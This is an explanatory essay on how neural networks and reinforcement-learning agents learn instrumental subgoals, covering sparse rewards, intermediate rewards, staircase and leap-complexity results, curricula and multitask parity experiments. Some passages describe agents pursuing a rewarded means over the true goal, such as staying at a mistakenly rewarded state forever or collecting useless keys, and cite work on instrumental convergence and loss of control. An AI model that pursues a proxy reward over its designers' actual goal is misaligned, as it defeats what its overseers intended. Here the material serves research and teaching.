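# When Trained Systems Learn Reusable Subgoals: Inductive Bias and Sample Efficiency in Instrumental Behaviour

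## What an instrumental subgoal is, and what it costs to learn one

An instrumental subgoal is an intermediate result worth reaching only because it helps to reach something else, which philosophers would call a means rather than an end. The distinction matters in machine learning because many tasks give a reward only after the last of several steps, so a program that learns by trial and error must find the earlier steps first. Researchers study when such programs learn the steps as separate, reusable pieces, how much experience this takes, and whether a step that began as a means remains one.

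An agent (a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions) is in a room with a key on the floor and a locked door. It can walk around, pick up the key and, while holding it, open the door. It receives a reward, a number it is trained to increase, only when the door opens. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the door opens or time runs out. Opening the door is the *terminal goal* because it is rewarded directly. Holding the key is an *instrumental subgoal* because it brings no reward itself and would be useless if the door were already open. A standard test environment called DoorKey is nearly the same. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a task in which the agent must fetch the key, open the door and walk to a green square, and is rewarded only for reaching the square.

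Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on rewards, describes this difference with the terms "reward" and "value". Reward is what an agent receives in a state now, and value is the reward it can expect from that state onwards. The key has value but no reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an everyday example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that cooks for her needs to know whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and wants to stay healthy, but her choice doesn't reveal which.

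A *skill* is a piece of computation or behaviour, such as fetching an object, that an agent can use in more than one task. Researchers call a skill an *option* if it comes with conditions for starting and stopping, so that the agent can choose it as if it were one action. *IR-VIC* (Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of adding salt, which is a subgoal in cooking many different dishes. Reusing subgoals should improve *sample efficiency*, which is high when a learner needs little experience (few examples, steps or episodes) to reach a given performance.

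### How a reward changes a network

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how much a slight change to each weight would raise or lower the network's error, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is local, meaning that a weight moves only if a slight change to it alone would change the error.

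In the key room nobody supplies correct actions to compare with, so there is no error in the ordinary sense. The network instead computes a policy, a probability for each action in each situation. A policy gradient method lets the agent act, adds up the reward that followed, and raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. The oldest version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Apart from a factor that discounts later rewards, the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its update as

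θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, G for the reward that followed the action, and b for a baseline, usually the reward expected in situation s. The last term is the direction in weight space that makes action a more probable in that situation.

Suppose an agent holding the key opens the door with probability 1 in 100, and a single weight controls that probability through a logistic (S-shaped) function. The agent opens the door and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0, the update adds 0.99 to the weight, which raises the probability to about 2.6 in 100. With a step size of 0.1, the probability rises only to 1.1 in 100, so the agent may learn very little from one lucky episode. If the reward is 0, the update is 0 and the weight doesn't change, whatever the agent did.

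Researchers call a reward *sparse* when it comes only at the end of a long sequence of correct actions. The reward is also sparse when a language model is trained only on whether its final answer is correct. Common training methods sample several answers to each question and use their average reward as the baseline. If every answer fails, each reward equals the average, and, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the question contributes no gradient. The same is true of a question that the model always gets right.

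### Ten thousand episodes or two hundred

Suppose an untrained agent, wandering at random, reaches the key in 1 episode of 100 and, once it has the key, gets through the door in 1 of 100. It does both in the same episode with probability 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the first reward takes about 10,000 episodes on average. After 10,000 episodes, about 37 agents in 100 would still have seen no reward.

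If the agent also gets a small bonus for picking up the key, it will first earn that bonus after about 100 episodes. If it then fetches the key every time, it needs about 100 more to open the door, for a total of 200. The waiting times now add instead of multiplying, so the savings grow with each step. With a third step at the same odds, the agent would need about 300 episodes with a bonus for each intermediate step and 1,000,000 without.

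An agent that already knows how to fetch keys from some other task gets the same benefit without a bonus. In ten rooms with the same kind of key but different doors, an agent that starts afresh in each room needs about 100,000 episodes in total. One that keeps the key skill needs 10,000 in the first room and about 100 in each of the other nine, or 10,900 in total. If one extra task rewards the key alone, the total falls to 1,100. These figures assume that an agent can learn from a single success, which the small steps of a real policy gradient do not allow, so they are a better guide to how reusing a skill reduces training than to how much it does.

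Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, measured such a saving in a small maze. Locked doors block all three routes to the exit, and each door has a key of its own colour. One set of agents earned only 10 points for reaching the exit. The other also earned 2 points for each key picked up and each door opened. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting action probabilities directly.

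| Training episodes | Wins in 100 trials, reward at exit only | Wins in 100 trials, keys and doors rewarded too |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 90 |
| 80 | 10 | 100 |
| 120 | 43 | 100 |
| 160 | 74 | 100 |

After 160 episodes, the agents without subgoal rewards had still not reached the level the others had reached after 40. The saving is well short of fiftyfold, probably because the maze is small enough for an agent to find the exit by chance fairly often. Zhai and colleagues saw the same pattern with larger neural-network methods, including policy gradients.

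Rewarded subgoals also help when there is no exploration, and so no luck, involved. Zhai and colleagues analyse value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps through all the states and updates each one's estimated value from those of its neighbours. Each sweep spreads the influence of a reward back by one step. With a reward only at the exit, value iteration takes as many sweeps as there are steps from start to exit. With rewarded subgoals that the agent must pass once each in a fixed order, it takes only as many sweeps as there are steps in the longest gap between them. In their example grid, this reduces the number of sweeps from 8 to 3.

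Evidence that reusing subgoals across tasks helps is less clear-cut. Modhe and colleagues let an agent learn options in one maze without any external reward and identified the places where its next action depended most on which option it was following. They then gave agents in new mazes a bonus for visiting similar places. In six large rooms, these agents reached the goal 92.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for agents given a bonus for unfamiliar places only. In three small rooms, the rates were 99.3% and 99.7% respectively, so the discovered subgoals didn't help where the task was already easy.

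### When the first reward never comes

If training ends before the model receives its first reward, there is no learning to speed up. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) created this situation in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a puzzle. The model reads a list of connections that form a star, with a centre and several branches, and must write out the path from the centre to a named tip. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never produced a correct answer during training, and it learned nothing from a plain policy gradient method.

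Three methods designed for harder conditions also failed. Two of them score individual reasoning steps by having a model continue from partway through an attempt and measuring the share of continuations that succeed. When no continuation succeeds, every step gets the same score. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to write the continuations, which produced a usable score for about half the steps or more, but the learner still failed. They suspect that the stronger models worked too differently from the learner for their scores to help it.

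A *curriculum*, meaning any ordering or mixture of training tasks in which easier ones prepare for harder ones, solved the problem. When half the puzzles had five branches of five nodes, the model learned those and then the large ones, with the same plain method as before. Other easy puzzles did not work. With two branches of five nodes in the mixture, the model learned to try two branches and then commit itself. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list and never backtrack. Neither habit helps with ten long branches. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so the experimenter does not have to guess the right one. Prakash and Buvanesh propose that the useful puzzles teach skills, such as following a branch to its tip and backtracking, and that the model then searches among skills instead of single words. They did not test this interpretation, and the evidence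 comes from one type of puzzle and one small model.

*Partial credit*, a training signal that improves when only part of the solution is right, can serve the same purpose within a single task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports programming problems that a language model never solved, so a reward for passing every test gave it nothing to learn from. A reward for the share of tests passed got learning started, but progress with that reward alone soon levelled off, and fully correct programs stayed below 1%. Training then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and the share of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

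Rewarding a means can also distract an agent from the end. Zhai and colleagues construct a grid where a stopping place gives a reward of 100 each time the agent enters it and the exit gives 10, so the best policy is never to leave. A key that can be picked up only once per episode cannot keep the agent from leaving in this way, but rewarding it can still cause a detour. In a maze with four doors, agents that earned 10 points at the exit learned a 24-step route with more keys and doors along it. When the exit gave 1,000 points, they took the shortest route, which was 12 steps. Marklund and colleagues prove a more extreme result for a model with three states: a waiting state with no reward, a means with a penalty of 1 per step, and an end that gives a large reward and returns the agent to a long wait. If the training reward mistakenly gives even a twentieth of that large reward for the means,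 the agent maximizes its training reward by staying at the means forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

### Behaving, representing and valuing

When an agent fetches the key and opens the door, people readily say that it wants the key. Definitions do not make this phrase clearer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines instrumental goals as goals that an agent pursues for the sake of another goal and does not directly value, whereas Marklund and colleagues start from what the human's true reward expresses. These definitions coincide only if the agent has come to value exactly what the designer had in mind, which is often in dispute. It helps to split "wants the key" into three claims, each with its own test.

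The agent *behaves* as if it had the subgoal if it fetches the key before going to the door in many different rooms. An observer can check this without looking inside the agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for unstated goals that show only in behaviour. But an agent with only two reflexes would also pass this test, if one made it step towards a key in view and the other made it step towards the door when holding a key.

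The network *represents* the subgoal if, before the agent gets the key, some pattern in the network's internal activity stands for getting it, and if changing that pattern changes where the agent goes. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) borrows a definition from psychology: a goal is a mental representation of a future object that the organism is committed to approach or avoid. By this definition, a learning agent needs a compact representation of its goal and a way to assess progress towards it. The pair of reflexes has neither. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to establish that it represents the subgoal, because behaviour alone can't show whether it does.

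An agent that *values* the subgoal for its own sake pursues the key even when the key doesn't help it get the reward. If the door is already open and the key is in the far corner, an agent for which the key is only a means walks straight out. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) expresses this idea with causal diagrams: an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. With the door open, no path leads from the key to the reward. An agent that still goes for the key is either maximising something that includes keys or repeating a habit regardless of its consequences. If it also finds its way round a new obstacle to reach the key, habit becomes the weaker explanation. Researchers have trained agents that keep collecting keys they have no use for.

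### What decides between equally good solutions

If every door in training is locked, an agent that values keys and an agent that values only open doors earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one training produces. That depends on *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner arrive at one solution when others fit its training data equally well.

Some of the inductive bias comes from the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about a key in one corner carries over to the rest of the room. The optimiser contributes too, because gradient descent moves in small steps from its starting point and so favours solutions it can reach through small improvements over those that need several parts in place at once. The data mixture also biases what the model learns, as when training on Prakash and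 Buvanesh's two-branch puzzles left their model with a two-branch search. Pretraining, a language model's earlier training on large amounts of text, determines which correct answers the model produces first, and a policy gradient can strengthen only what the model already produces.

Three questions apply to any system that seems to have learned a subgoal. The first is what signal it had for learning the subgoal: a separate reward, partial credit, an easier task, or only the rare episode in which the whole chain succeeds. The second is how many tasks share the subgoal, because the training needed to learn it is spread across them. The thesis of instrumental convergence is the extreme case, which *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) summarises as the claim that certain intermediate aims are useful across a wide range of final goals. The third question is what the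 system does when the subgoal stops being useful, for example whether it still fetches a key when the door is already open.

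## Learning a hard function through its easier parts

The value of partial credit is easiest to calculate in supervised learning, where a network sees inputs together with their correct outputs and doesn't have to explore. Suppose each input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1 at random, and the output depends on only four of them. The network has to find out which four. Call them x₁ to x₄, and compare two possible target functions:

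- the lone product, x₁x₂x₃x₄
- the staircase, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The lone product is a *parity*, which means its value depends only on whether the number of −1s among certain bits is odd or even. The staircase contains the same product and three shorter ones that lead up to it. Each shorter product is like a key that earns a bonus, because it is a step towards the next product and also contributes directly to the output.

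Parities are hard to learn because learning part of one doesn't improve a network's accuracy. If the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and a network outputs x₁x₂x₃, it has the right sign exactly half the time, since x₄ is as often +1 as −1. A network that always outputs +1 does equally well. Any two different products of bits have a *correlation* of 0, meaning the average of one times the other over all inputs is 0.

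### Why gradient descent stalls on the lone product

Each neuron in a two-layer network multiplies every bit by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curved function σ. The network's output is a weighted sum of its neurons. At the start of training, each of a neuron's weights has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100. As long as the network's output is close to 0, gradient descent changes the weight wᵢ in proportion to the average, over all inputs, of

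f(x) · σ′(w·x) · xᵢ

Here f(x) is the correct output, w·x is the neuron's weighted sum and σ′ is the slope of σ at that sum.

For the lone product and the weight w₄, multiplying x₁x₂x₃x₄ by x₄ leaves x₁x₂x₃, because x₄² = 1. The average is therefore the correlation between x₁x₂x₃ and the slope, which depends on those three bits only through w₁, w₂ and w₃. Up to a constant factor, this correlation is w₁w₂w₃, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. For an irrelevant bit such as x₅, nothing cancels, and the average is about the product of five weights, or 0.00001. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives the general rule that a product of k bits produces a signal of about d^(−(k−1)/2) for each bit it contains and d^(−(k+1)/2) for every other bit.

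So the gradient favours the right four bits, but only slightly. Online gradient descent, the version in these analyses, takes one step for each new random example instead of averaging over all inputs. For a single example, the quantity above is around 1 in size and almost as likely to be negative as positive. Distinguishing an average of 0.001 from 0 therefore takes about 1/0.001², or a million, examples.

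In the staircase, the term x₁ gives w₁ a strong signal from the start, because x₁ times x₁ is always 1. The signal for w₂ comes from the term x₁x₂ and is proportional to w₁, so it becomes strong once w₁ has grown. The signal for w₃ is proportional to w₁w₂, and the signal for w₄ to w₁w₂w₃. With d = 100 and constants left out, the sizes are:

| Term | Weight | Signal at the start | Signal once the earlier weights have grown |
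|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | w₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | w₂ | 0.1 | about 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | w₃ | 0.01 | about 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | w₄ | 0.001 | about 1 |

Learning the whole staircase takes on the order of d steps. It can't take far fewer, because each example also randomly changes the weights of the irrelevant bits, and with a step size much above 1/d these changes would outweigh the signal.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran the comparison in *The staircase property* (2021), using 30 bits and products of up to ten of them. A five-layer network learned the ten-step staircase almost perfectly, learning its terms from shortest to longest. The same network with the same settings made no progress when the target was only the product of ten bits.

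### How many steps can be missing

The 2021 paper defines a function as having the *staircase property* if every product of two or more bits in the function contains another of the function's products that is exactly one bit shorter. This condition turned out to be stricter than necessary. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, require only that the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has this *merged-staircase property*, because the single bits can come first and the long product then adds no new bits. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ lacks it, because x₃x₄ adds two new bits at once.

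For wide two-layer networks that see each random example only once, Abbe and colleagues prove that this property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. Their argument relies on the initial weights, of size 1/√d, shrinking towards 0 as d grows. With x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, the weight w₁ grows without trouble, but the signal for w₂ is proportional to w₃ and vice versa, so if both weights start at 0, they stay at 0.

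The property is also nearly sufficient. The exceptions are functions with certain symmetries, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged, so the weights for x₁ and x₂ grow identically, as do those for x₃ and x₄. The network then can't distinguish x₁x₃ from x₂x₃. Almost any change to the coefficients breaks the symmetry, and if the coefficients are random, the probability of getting an exception is 0.

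*Leap complexity*, from the 2023 paper, measures how far a function is from having the property. Put the products in the order that keeps the jumps as small as possible, where a jump is the number of new bits that a product brings in. The largest remaining jump is the function's leap. Merged staircases have leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and the lone product of four bits has leap 4. According to Abbe and colleagues, a function with leap k takes about d^max(k−1, 1) steps of online gradient descent, up to logarithmic factors. With those factors and all constants left out, the formula gives:

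| Function | Leap | Steps for d = 100 | Steps for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

A single term halfway up the staircase helps almost as much as the full staircase, but one at the bottom still leaves a jump of three bits. In Zhai and colleagues' value iteration, the computation needed grew only in proportion to the longest gap between subgoals, whereas here it is multiplied by d for each bit beyond two in the largest jump.

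The exponent k − 1 comes from a balance between signal and noise. Abbe and colleagues sketch the calculation for a neuron whose k relevant weights all have the same value α, which starts at 1/√d. With step size η, each step adds about ηα^(k−1) to α on average. For k above 2, growth is slowest at the beginning, and α reaches about 1 after T steps, where ηT is about d^(k/2 − 1). Noise from individual examples accumulates like a random walk, to about η√T, which must stay below the starting value of 1/√d. Both conditions hold when T is about d^(k−1) and η is about d^(−k/2). For k = 4 and d = 100, that means a million steps of size 0.0001.

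During most of those steps, the weights gradually align with the relevant bits while the error hardly changes. Once they are aligned, the error drops suddenly. A function with several large jumps has a learning curve with several plateaus. In one of the 2023 experiments, a network with 300 neurons learned a sum of four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before, and its error fell in separate drops after long plateaus. Someone who stopped training on a plateau could easily conclude that the network would never learn the next product.

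The staircase helps only a learner that changes its own features. A linear method, which computes a fixed set of features from the input and learns only how to weight them, needs on the order of d⁴ examples for both the staircase and the lone product. It can fit x₁x₂ early, but this doesn't change the features it can use to fit x₁x₂x₃.

### Proof and conjecture

The general form of the leap formula is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues expect it to hold for fully connected networks with random initial weights, whether the inputs are random bits or normally distributed numbers, as long as the number of inputs that affect the output stays fixed as d grows. They again exclude rare functions with awkward symmetries.

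Their proof covers only Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks. It also changes the training so that the first layer trains before the second, and a correction after each step keeps the weights from growing too large. The functions it covers are single products and sums of nested products in which each product adds at least two new inputs. Within these limits the result is tight. A product of k inputs takes about d^(k−1) steps to learn. If training of the first layer stops earlier by more than a logarithmic factor, a narrow network can't fit the product at all, no matter how its second layer is trained afterwards.

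For random bits, the 2022 paper proves that a number of steps proportional to d is enough to learn the staircase but not the lone product. The d³ figure for the lone product of bits is still a conjecture, though a lower bound supports it. Any method that learns only from noisy averages of the output times some function of the input needs on the order of d^k queries to learn a function of bits with leap k. This matches the computation conjectured for gradient descent, which would take d^(k−1) steps and update d weights per neuron at each step. However, the bound doesn't strictly cover online gradient descent, because it works from single examples.

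### Using each example twice

All of these results assume that the network never sees the same example twice, which is unrealistic for most training outside language models. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, changed only this assumption, taking two gradient steps in a row on each example. With Gaussian inputs, their method picks up at least some of the relevant directions of any polynomial target in at most about d(log d)² steps. Picking up a direction means that the weights reach an overlap with it that doesn't shrink as d grows, which is the slow part of learning. For the product x₁x₂x₃, one pass takes about d² steps. With d = 10,000, that is a hundred million steps, compared with fewer than a million for their method, again leaving out constants.

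The first step on an example adds the input to the weights, scaled by a small multiple of the correct output y. At the second step, the network takes the dot product of its weights with the same input. The dot product of the input with itself is about d, which makes y's contribution large enough for the curved function σ to act on it nonlinearly, so the second update includes terms such as y². For Gaussian inputs, y² is x₁²x₂²x₃², which is larger on average when x₁ is far from 0. The network can therefore detect that x₁ matters without having learned anything about x₂ and x₃.

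If y can only be +1 or −1, then y² is always 1 and every function of y has the form a + by, so applying a nonlinear function to y adds no information. Parities stay hard because they take only these two values. Arnaboldi and colleagues show that a network cannot learn sign(x₁x₂x₃), the parity of the signs of three Gaussian inputs, in roughly d steps even when it uses every example twice.

An easier part still helps when data is reused. In simulations with the target x₁² − 1 + sign(x₁x₂x₃), the network found x₁ in about d log d steps, then x₂ and x₃ in about as many more. This also worked when x₁² − 1 was replaced by a fourth-degree polynomial of x₁ that takes about d³ steps to learn in a single pass. Reusing data therefore lets more terms serve as a first step, but learning the rest still requires one.

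It is less certain that these savings appear in ordinary training, where an example returns only after many others. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect that they do, because an example's effect on the model should survive if the examples in between are nearly unrelated to it. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reusing examples could at best reduce the number needed to about d^(k/2), or d^1.5 for the product of three Gaussian inputs. The later method found the relevant directions with fewer examples, so the conjecture looks too pessimistic for targets whose outputs take many values.

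### Labels for the intermediate results

The staircase combines the partial credit for all the products into a single number. Someone who knows how to break a task down can instead give the network a separate label for each intermediate result. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove how much this can help with a far larger parity in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. The input is a string of d bits, now written as 0 and 1, and the output is the parity of an unknown half of them. Both the number of relevant bits and the leap grow with d.

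With intermediate labels, the network learns to output a series of results that ends with the answer. It starts with the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then combines these in pairs, and continues until one result is left. If d = 32, there are 16 relevant bits and 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 results, the last of which is the answer. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results along with the input, but afterwards it has to rely on its own.

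Wies and colleagues show that, with the labels, a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, learns the task to any desired accuracy in a number of updates polynomial in d. Without the labels, full gradient descent, which averages over all inputs at every step, needs exponentially many updates to do noticeably better than guessing.

In the proof of the polynomial half, each result depends on just two earlier values and can be computed from them with a simple formula. If s is the sum of two bits, then 2s² − 4s + 1 equals 1 when s is 0 or 2, and −1 when s is 1. A theorem by Wang and colleagues on recurrent networks guarantees that gradient descent learns such formulas. The number of updates it requires is polynomial in the length of the sequence but exponential in the number of values each result depends on, which is 2 with the labels and d/2 without them.

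The remaining part deals with mistakes that carry forward when the network reads its own results. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one result would be wrong even if all earlier results were correct, so the answer's error rate is at most the sum of these individual error rates. With 15 results and an error rate of 0.1% each, the answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

Wies and colleagues rely on a 2017 result by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues for the exponential half, which is based on the number of possible targets. The gradient for a given weight depends on the target only through the correlation between the target and some function g of the input, which describes how the output changes with that weight. Different parities have zero correlation with each other, so the squares of g's correlations with all of them sum to at most the average of g². With d = 32, there are about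 600 million ways to choose 16 bits, so a typical correlation is at most about 1/25,000 of the size of g. With d = 100, it is less than one part in 300 trillion. Almost every target therefore produces nearly the same gradient, and a small rounding error is enough to hide the difference.

This makes half-parities hard for gradient descent, but not for every method. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the half, so linear algebra can solve the problem if the labels contain no errors. Wies and colleagues also note that their exponential bound does not extend to stochastic gradient descent, which works from small samples, because other researchers have constructed special initial weights from which it learns parities efficiently. Networks with these weights in effect carry out a different algorithm, and random initialization would almost never produce such weights.

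A second theorem in the same paper extends beyond parities to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function. If the training data include a label for the output of every gate, the recurrent network learns the function in polynomially many updates. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time method to learn without the gate labels, whether or not the method uses gradients.

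Wies and colleagues tested half-parities on a BERT-base-sized transformer, the type of network behind current language models. With intermediate labels, it learned the 32-bit task easily. Without them, it had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps. When a network did learn, its accuracy rose from near chance to above 95% soon after it began to improve, which resembles the plateaus and drops of the smaller networks.

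The method needs about d/2 labels per example, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage. If the labels are themselves parities, the leap picture suggests that it couldn't. With ten intermediate labels and the answer, at least one of the eleven parities would have to bring in at least d/22 new bits, which grows with d. Another kind of label could do better. For instance, the plain sum of the relevant bits would identify all of them at once, though the network would still have to learn to compute their parity.

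### From random bits to real data

The leap results concern how quickly a network finds the relevant inputs, but finding them is not always enough to learn the function quickly. In one experiment in the 2023 paper, a two-layer network with 50 Gaussian inputs quickly identified the three that matter in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, but then struggled to fit the function. A five-layer network fitted it faster, and Abbe and colleagues leave the reason open. When the output depends on many inputs, computing it from them may become harder than finding them.

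The starting point of training is also part of the inductive bias, even when it contains no information about the task. A two-layer network can learn the parity of all d bits if each initial weight is randomly set to one of two values. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that it can't do so in a polynomial number of steps if the initial weights are Gaussian.

The most artificial assumption is that the inputs are independent. In photographs and text, easy and hard features tend to occur together, and Bardone and Goldt (2024) show in *Sliding Down the Stairs* that this correlation alone can provide a first step. They train a network to distinguish pure noise from data with extra structure along two directions. The easy direction shows up in how pairs of inputs vary together, while the hard one shows up only in statistics that relate more than two inputs at a time.

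A single neuron needs about d³ examples to find the hard direction if the variation along the two directions is independent, but only about d (log d)² if it is positively correlated. This is because the correlation adds a term to the signal for the hard direction that is proportional to the progress already made on the easy one, as in the staircase. In a two-layer network with d = 128, learning of the hard direction became visible after about 10,000 steps with the correlation and about a million without it.

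This works without labelled intermediate results and without easier terms in the target itself. Easier tasks in the same training data can also help, as they did for Prakash and Buvanesh's language model. Bardone and Goldt point out that the error of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, falls smoothly, much as it does in the correlated version of their model, whereas the independent version has plateaus. This fits the idea that natural images contain many easier parts that lead to harder ones, but the evidence is indirect because photographs differ from the model in many other ways that could also smooth the curve.

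## Tasks that share parts: how often a skill is used

When a network learns many tasks at once, it can learn the easier parts of one task from the others. How soon it learns a part then depends on both how hard the part is and how many training examples need it. Parities are convenient for studying this because researchers can choose exactly which bits each task needs and how often each task appears.

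*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *multitask sparse parity* for this purpose. Each input starts with one control bit per task, exactly one of which is on, and the remaining bits are random task bits. If control bit 2 is on and task 2 uses task bits 2 and 7, the correct answer is the parity of those two bits. Each task has its own set of bits, so learning one parity doesn't give the answer to another.

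The main experiment had 500 tasks, each the parity of three out of 100 task bits. Task frequencies followed a power law, with task number i appearing in proportion to 1/i^1.4, so the most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. A batch of 20,000 examples contains about 7,000 of the most common task and about one of the rarest.

A network with one hidden layer learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. Its error on each task stayed level for a while and then dropped suddenly, as it does with a single parity. The drops came at different times, so the average error over all 500 tasks fell smoothly. A smooth learning curve can therefore be the average of many sudden gains in individual skills.

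### From frequency to learning time

Michaud and colleagues explain these curves with a model in which a network has either learned a skill or not, and the number of steps a skill takes is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the most common task takes 100 steps, the model gives:

| Task number | Frequency relative to task 1 | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 1/25 | 2,500 |
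| 100 | 1/630 | 63,000 |
| 500 | 1/6,000 | 600,000 |

Under this model, a network trained ten times as long learns roughly five times as many tasks, but its average error only halves because the additional tasks are rare. If a skill requires some minimum number of different examples and a fixed dataset contains fewer, the network won't learn that skill however many times training repeats the data.

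The inverse relation between frequency and steps is an assumption in this model. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive it for a simplified learner that already has the finished parity of every task built in. The learner only has to turn each parity up to full strength. It has two weights for each skill, and their product is the skill's strength. If r is the strength as a fraction of its target, r₀ its value at the start, p the frequency of the skill and t the number of steps, then

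r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) e^(−cpt))

where c is a constant that depends on the step size and the size of the target. This is an S-shaped curve. Gradient descent changes each of the two weights in proportion to the other, so when both are small, neither grows quickly. As they grow, they speed each other up until there is little error left to correct.

If r₀ is one in a million, the strength reaches 10% when cpt is 11.6 and 90% when cpt is 16.0, so it stays below 10% for nearly three quarters of the time it takes to reach 90%. Because p and t appear only as a product, a skill that is half as common takes exactly twice as long to learn. With one weight per skill instead of two, growth would be fastest at the start, with no plateau.

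A real network has to discover the parities, so it learns more slowly than the simplified learner. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single skill and found that it was about 22 times slower. They used this factor to predict when a network would learn each of five skills, the most common of which appeared about 13 times as often as the rarest. The predictions matched the two-layer network, and a similar calculation worked for a transformer. A single factor is enough because all five skills are three-bit parities and so about equally hard.

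In all of these experiments, each example needs exactly one skill, but language is probably different. Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and found that the error on most words fell at several sizes rather than just one. They take this as a sign that most predictions use several skills.

### Combining atomic tasks

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) changes the parity task so that some examples need several skills. In this version, called *compositional multitask sparse parity*, no two tasks share a bit, and more than one control bit can be on. If the control bits for tasks 1 and 3 are both on, the answer is the parity of all the bits that either task uses. Examples with one control bit on are called *atomic*, and those with several on are called *composite*.

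The experiment used four atomic tasks, each the parity of four out of 64 task bits, and a composite task, the parity of all 16 of those bits. One group of 40 networks trained on equal amounts of all five tasks. Another 40 trained only on the composite task.

| Training examples | Networks that learned the composite task within 2 billion examples |
|---|---|
| Four atomic tasks and the composite task | 27 of 40 |
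| Composite task only | 0 of 40 |

Most of the 27 successful networks needed fewer than 200 million examples, although only a fifth of those were composite. The atomic tasks acted as a curriculum even though nobody put them in order. Networks learned the atomic tasks first because they were easier, and then the composite task.

If we ignore the control bits, the atomic tasks reduce the largest jump from 16 bits to four. For 64 bits, the leap formula gives about 10^27 steps for a 16-bit jump and about 260,000 for a four-bit jump. These figures leave out constants and assume a simpler training method, but they explain why no network learned the composite task without the atomic tasks.

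Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network calculates the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in its second, so it never has to learn a 16-bit parity directly. This would be reuse in the full sense, because the four results become inputs to a new calculation. Networks with only one hidden layer have no second layer in which to combine the parities, and they learned the composite task much more slowly, with 19 of 40 succeeding. But they still did better than networks trained on composite examples alone. Perhaps the atomic examples help in two ways, by showing which bits matter and by providing results to combine, and a network with one hidden layer benefits only from the first.

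Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived", and parities are an extreme case because they give no partial credit. They also point out that many narrow systems do well on narrow data, so a self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to train on a wide range of text.

### When five tasks need the same part

Suppose five tasks each make up 1% of the training examples, and each combines a part of its own with a part that all five need. Out of 10,000 examples, 100 involve each task's own part and 500 involve the shared part. If the network uses the same weights for the shared part in every task, and all five tasks push those weights in the same direction, the shared part receives five times as much training signal as each task's own part.

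If every part takes 1,000 relevant examples to learn, the network learns the shared part after 20,000 examples in total. It would need 100,000 if it had to learn a separate copy for each task. If the network can only learn a task's own part after the shared one, it needs 120,000 examples to learn the whole set of tasks with sharing and 200,000 without.

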